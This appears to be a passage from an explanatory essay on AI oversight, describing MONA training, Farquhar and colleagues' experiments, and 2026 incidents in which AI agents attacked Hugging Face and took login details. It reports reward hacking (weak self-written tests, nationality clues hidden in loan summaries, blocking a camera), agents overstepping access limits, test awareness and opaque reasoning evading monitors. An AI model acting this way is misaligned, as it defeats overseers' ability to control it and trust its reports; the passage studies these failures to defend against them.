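A_t is an overseer's approval of the action, based on the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because the agent never gets credit for what happens later. But the approval takes later steps into account, so the agent can still learn to take a step that helps much later, as long as the overseer can see why it would help.

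Suppose an agent faces an impossible exercise and has two possible opening moves. The numbers are invented, and neither move earns anything immediately.

| Opening move | Later reward | Overseer's approval | Ordinary credit | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a system outside the task for a way to cheat | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Report that the task looks impossible | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

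The agent learns to search under ordinary training but to report under MONA. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that the search is the start of a scheme, as long as they see no good reason for it. Multi-step schemes usually need preparation that looks pointless or odd to anyone who doesn't know the plan, and under MONA the agent gets no credit for that preparation when the plan succeeds.

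Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write tests so easy that faulty programs could pass. In the second, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from its summaries. The reward favoured decisions that depended on nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in the summaries. In the third, a gridworld, an agent could block a camera and then push more boxes into a hole than its designers wanted. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in all three settings, without anyone having to detect it.

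The drawback is that the agent can no longer discover good long-term strategies by trial and error if the overseer doesn't recognise them as good. In these experiments that was mostly harmless, because the strategies it missed were ways of cheating. It earned less of the reward that the designers measured but did more of what they wanted. On a task that demands superhuman work, missing good strategies could be a serious problem. An AI copying a strawberry might have to run an experiment whose purpose no human biologist could see, and a human overseer would rate that experiment poorly. A more capable AI could act as the overseer, but then people would have to trust its judgement.

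Developers can't avoid this drawback by letting the overseer wait to see how things turn out. If the overseer approves of an action because it led to success, the agent is again being rewarded for later outcomes, and the incentive to scheme returns. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. An agent that comes across the answers can still earn an immediate reward for copying them. Designers also have to decide how long a step is, because a step that lasts several hours could contain a whole scheme.

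All three settings were small, and two had only two steps, whereas some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days. The experiments support the reasoning behind MONA but don't show how much MONA would reduce an agent's useful ability on a long project.

### From present agents to much more capable ones

The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no known goal beyond passing hacking exercises and helping one another pass them. Investigators classified the reasoning of 100 of these agents, and that narrow goal was enough to interest most of them in other people's equipment and login details. But Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from people, although they can't rule out clearer cases. None of this shows that the agents had a lasting goal of gaining power,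 but a much more capable system could do great damage without one if it treated its limits the way these agents did.

Even a low rate of overstepping may be too high for a long project. Suppose copying a strawberry takes 1,000 pieces of work, and each has the 0.063 per cent chance of a serious lapse that Astra showed in ordinary coding. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one serious lapse is 1 − 0.99937^1000, or about 47 per cent. Most of these lapses would be minor by the standards of a laboratory inventing new biotechnology, but the worst ones there could be far worse than reading a company's messages.

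Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Leaving those tasks out hardly changed the comparison between the two models. But Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, saw such awareness in 41 per cent of its samples at one setting, and it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence either way. The bad results are uncertain too, because Astra often considered that AISI's exercise might be simulated, and it might have behaved better if it had been sure the targets were real. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, and most of what people know about the agents' motives in July comes from written reasoning.

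The agents did not stop overstepping on their own in either July incident. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the others. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and ended the runs within an hour. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A superhuman system would presumably be better at writing code that a careful reviewer accepts.

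The agents seem most likely to overstep when they can't see a permitted way to succeed. A strawberry AI would probably often be in that position, since nobody knows beforehand which methods will work. Its developers could reduce the pressure to overstep by rewarding the answer "this can't be done within the limits" in training. They would then have to make sure the AI didn't learn to give that answer whenever the work was hard.
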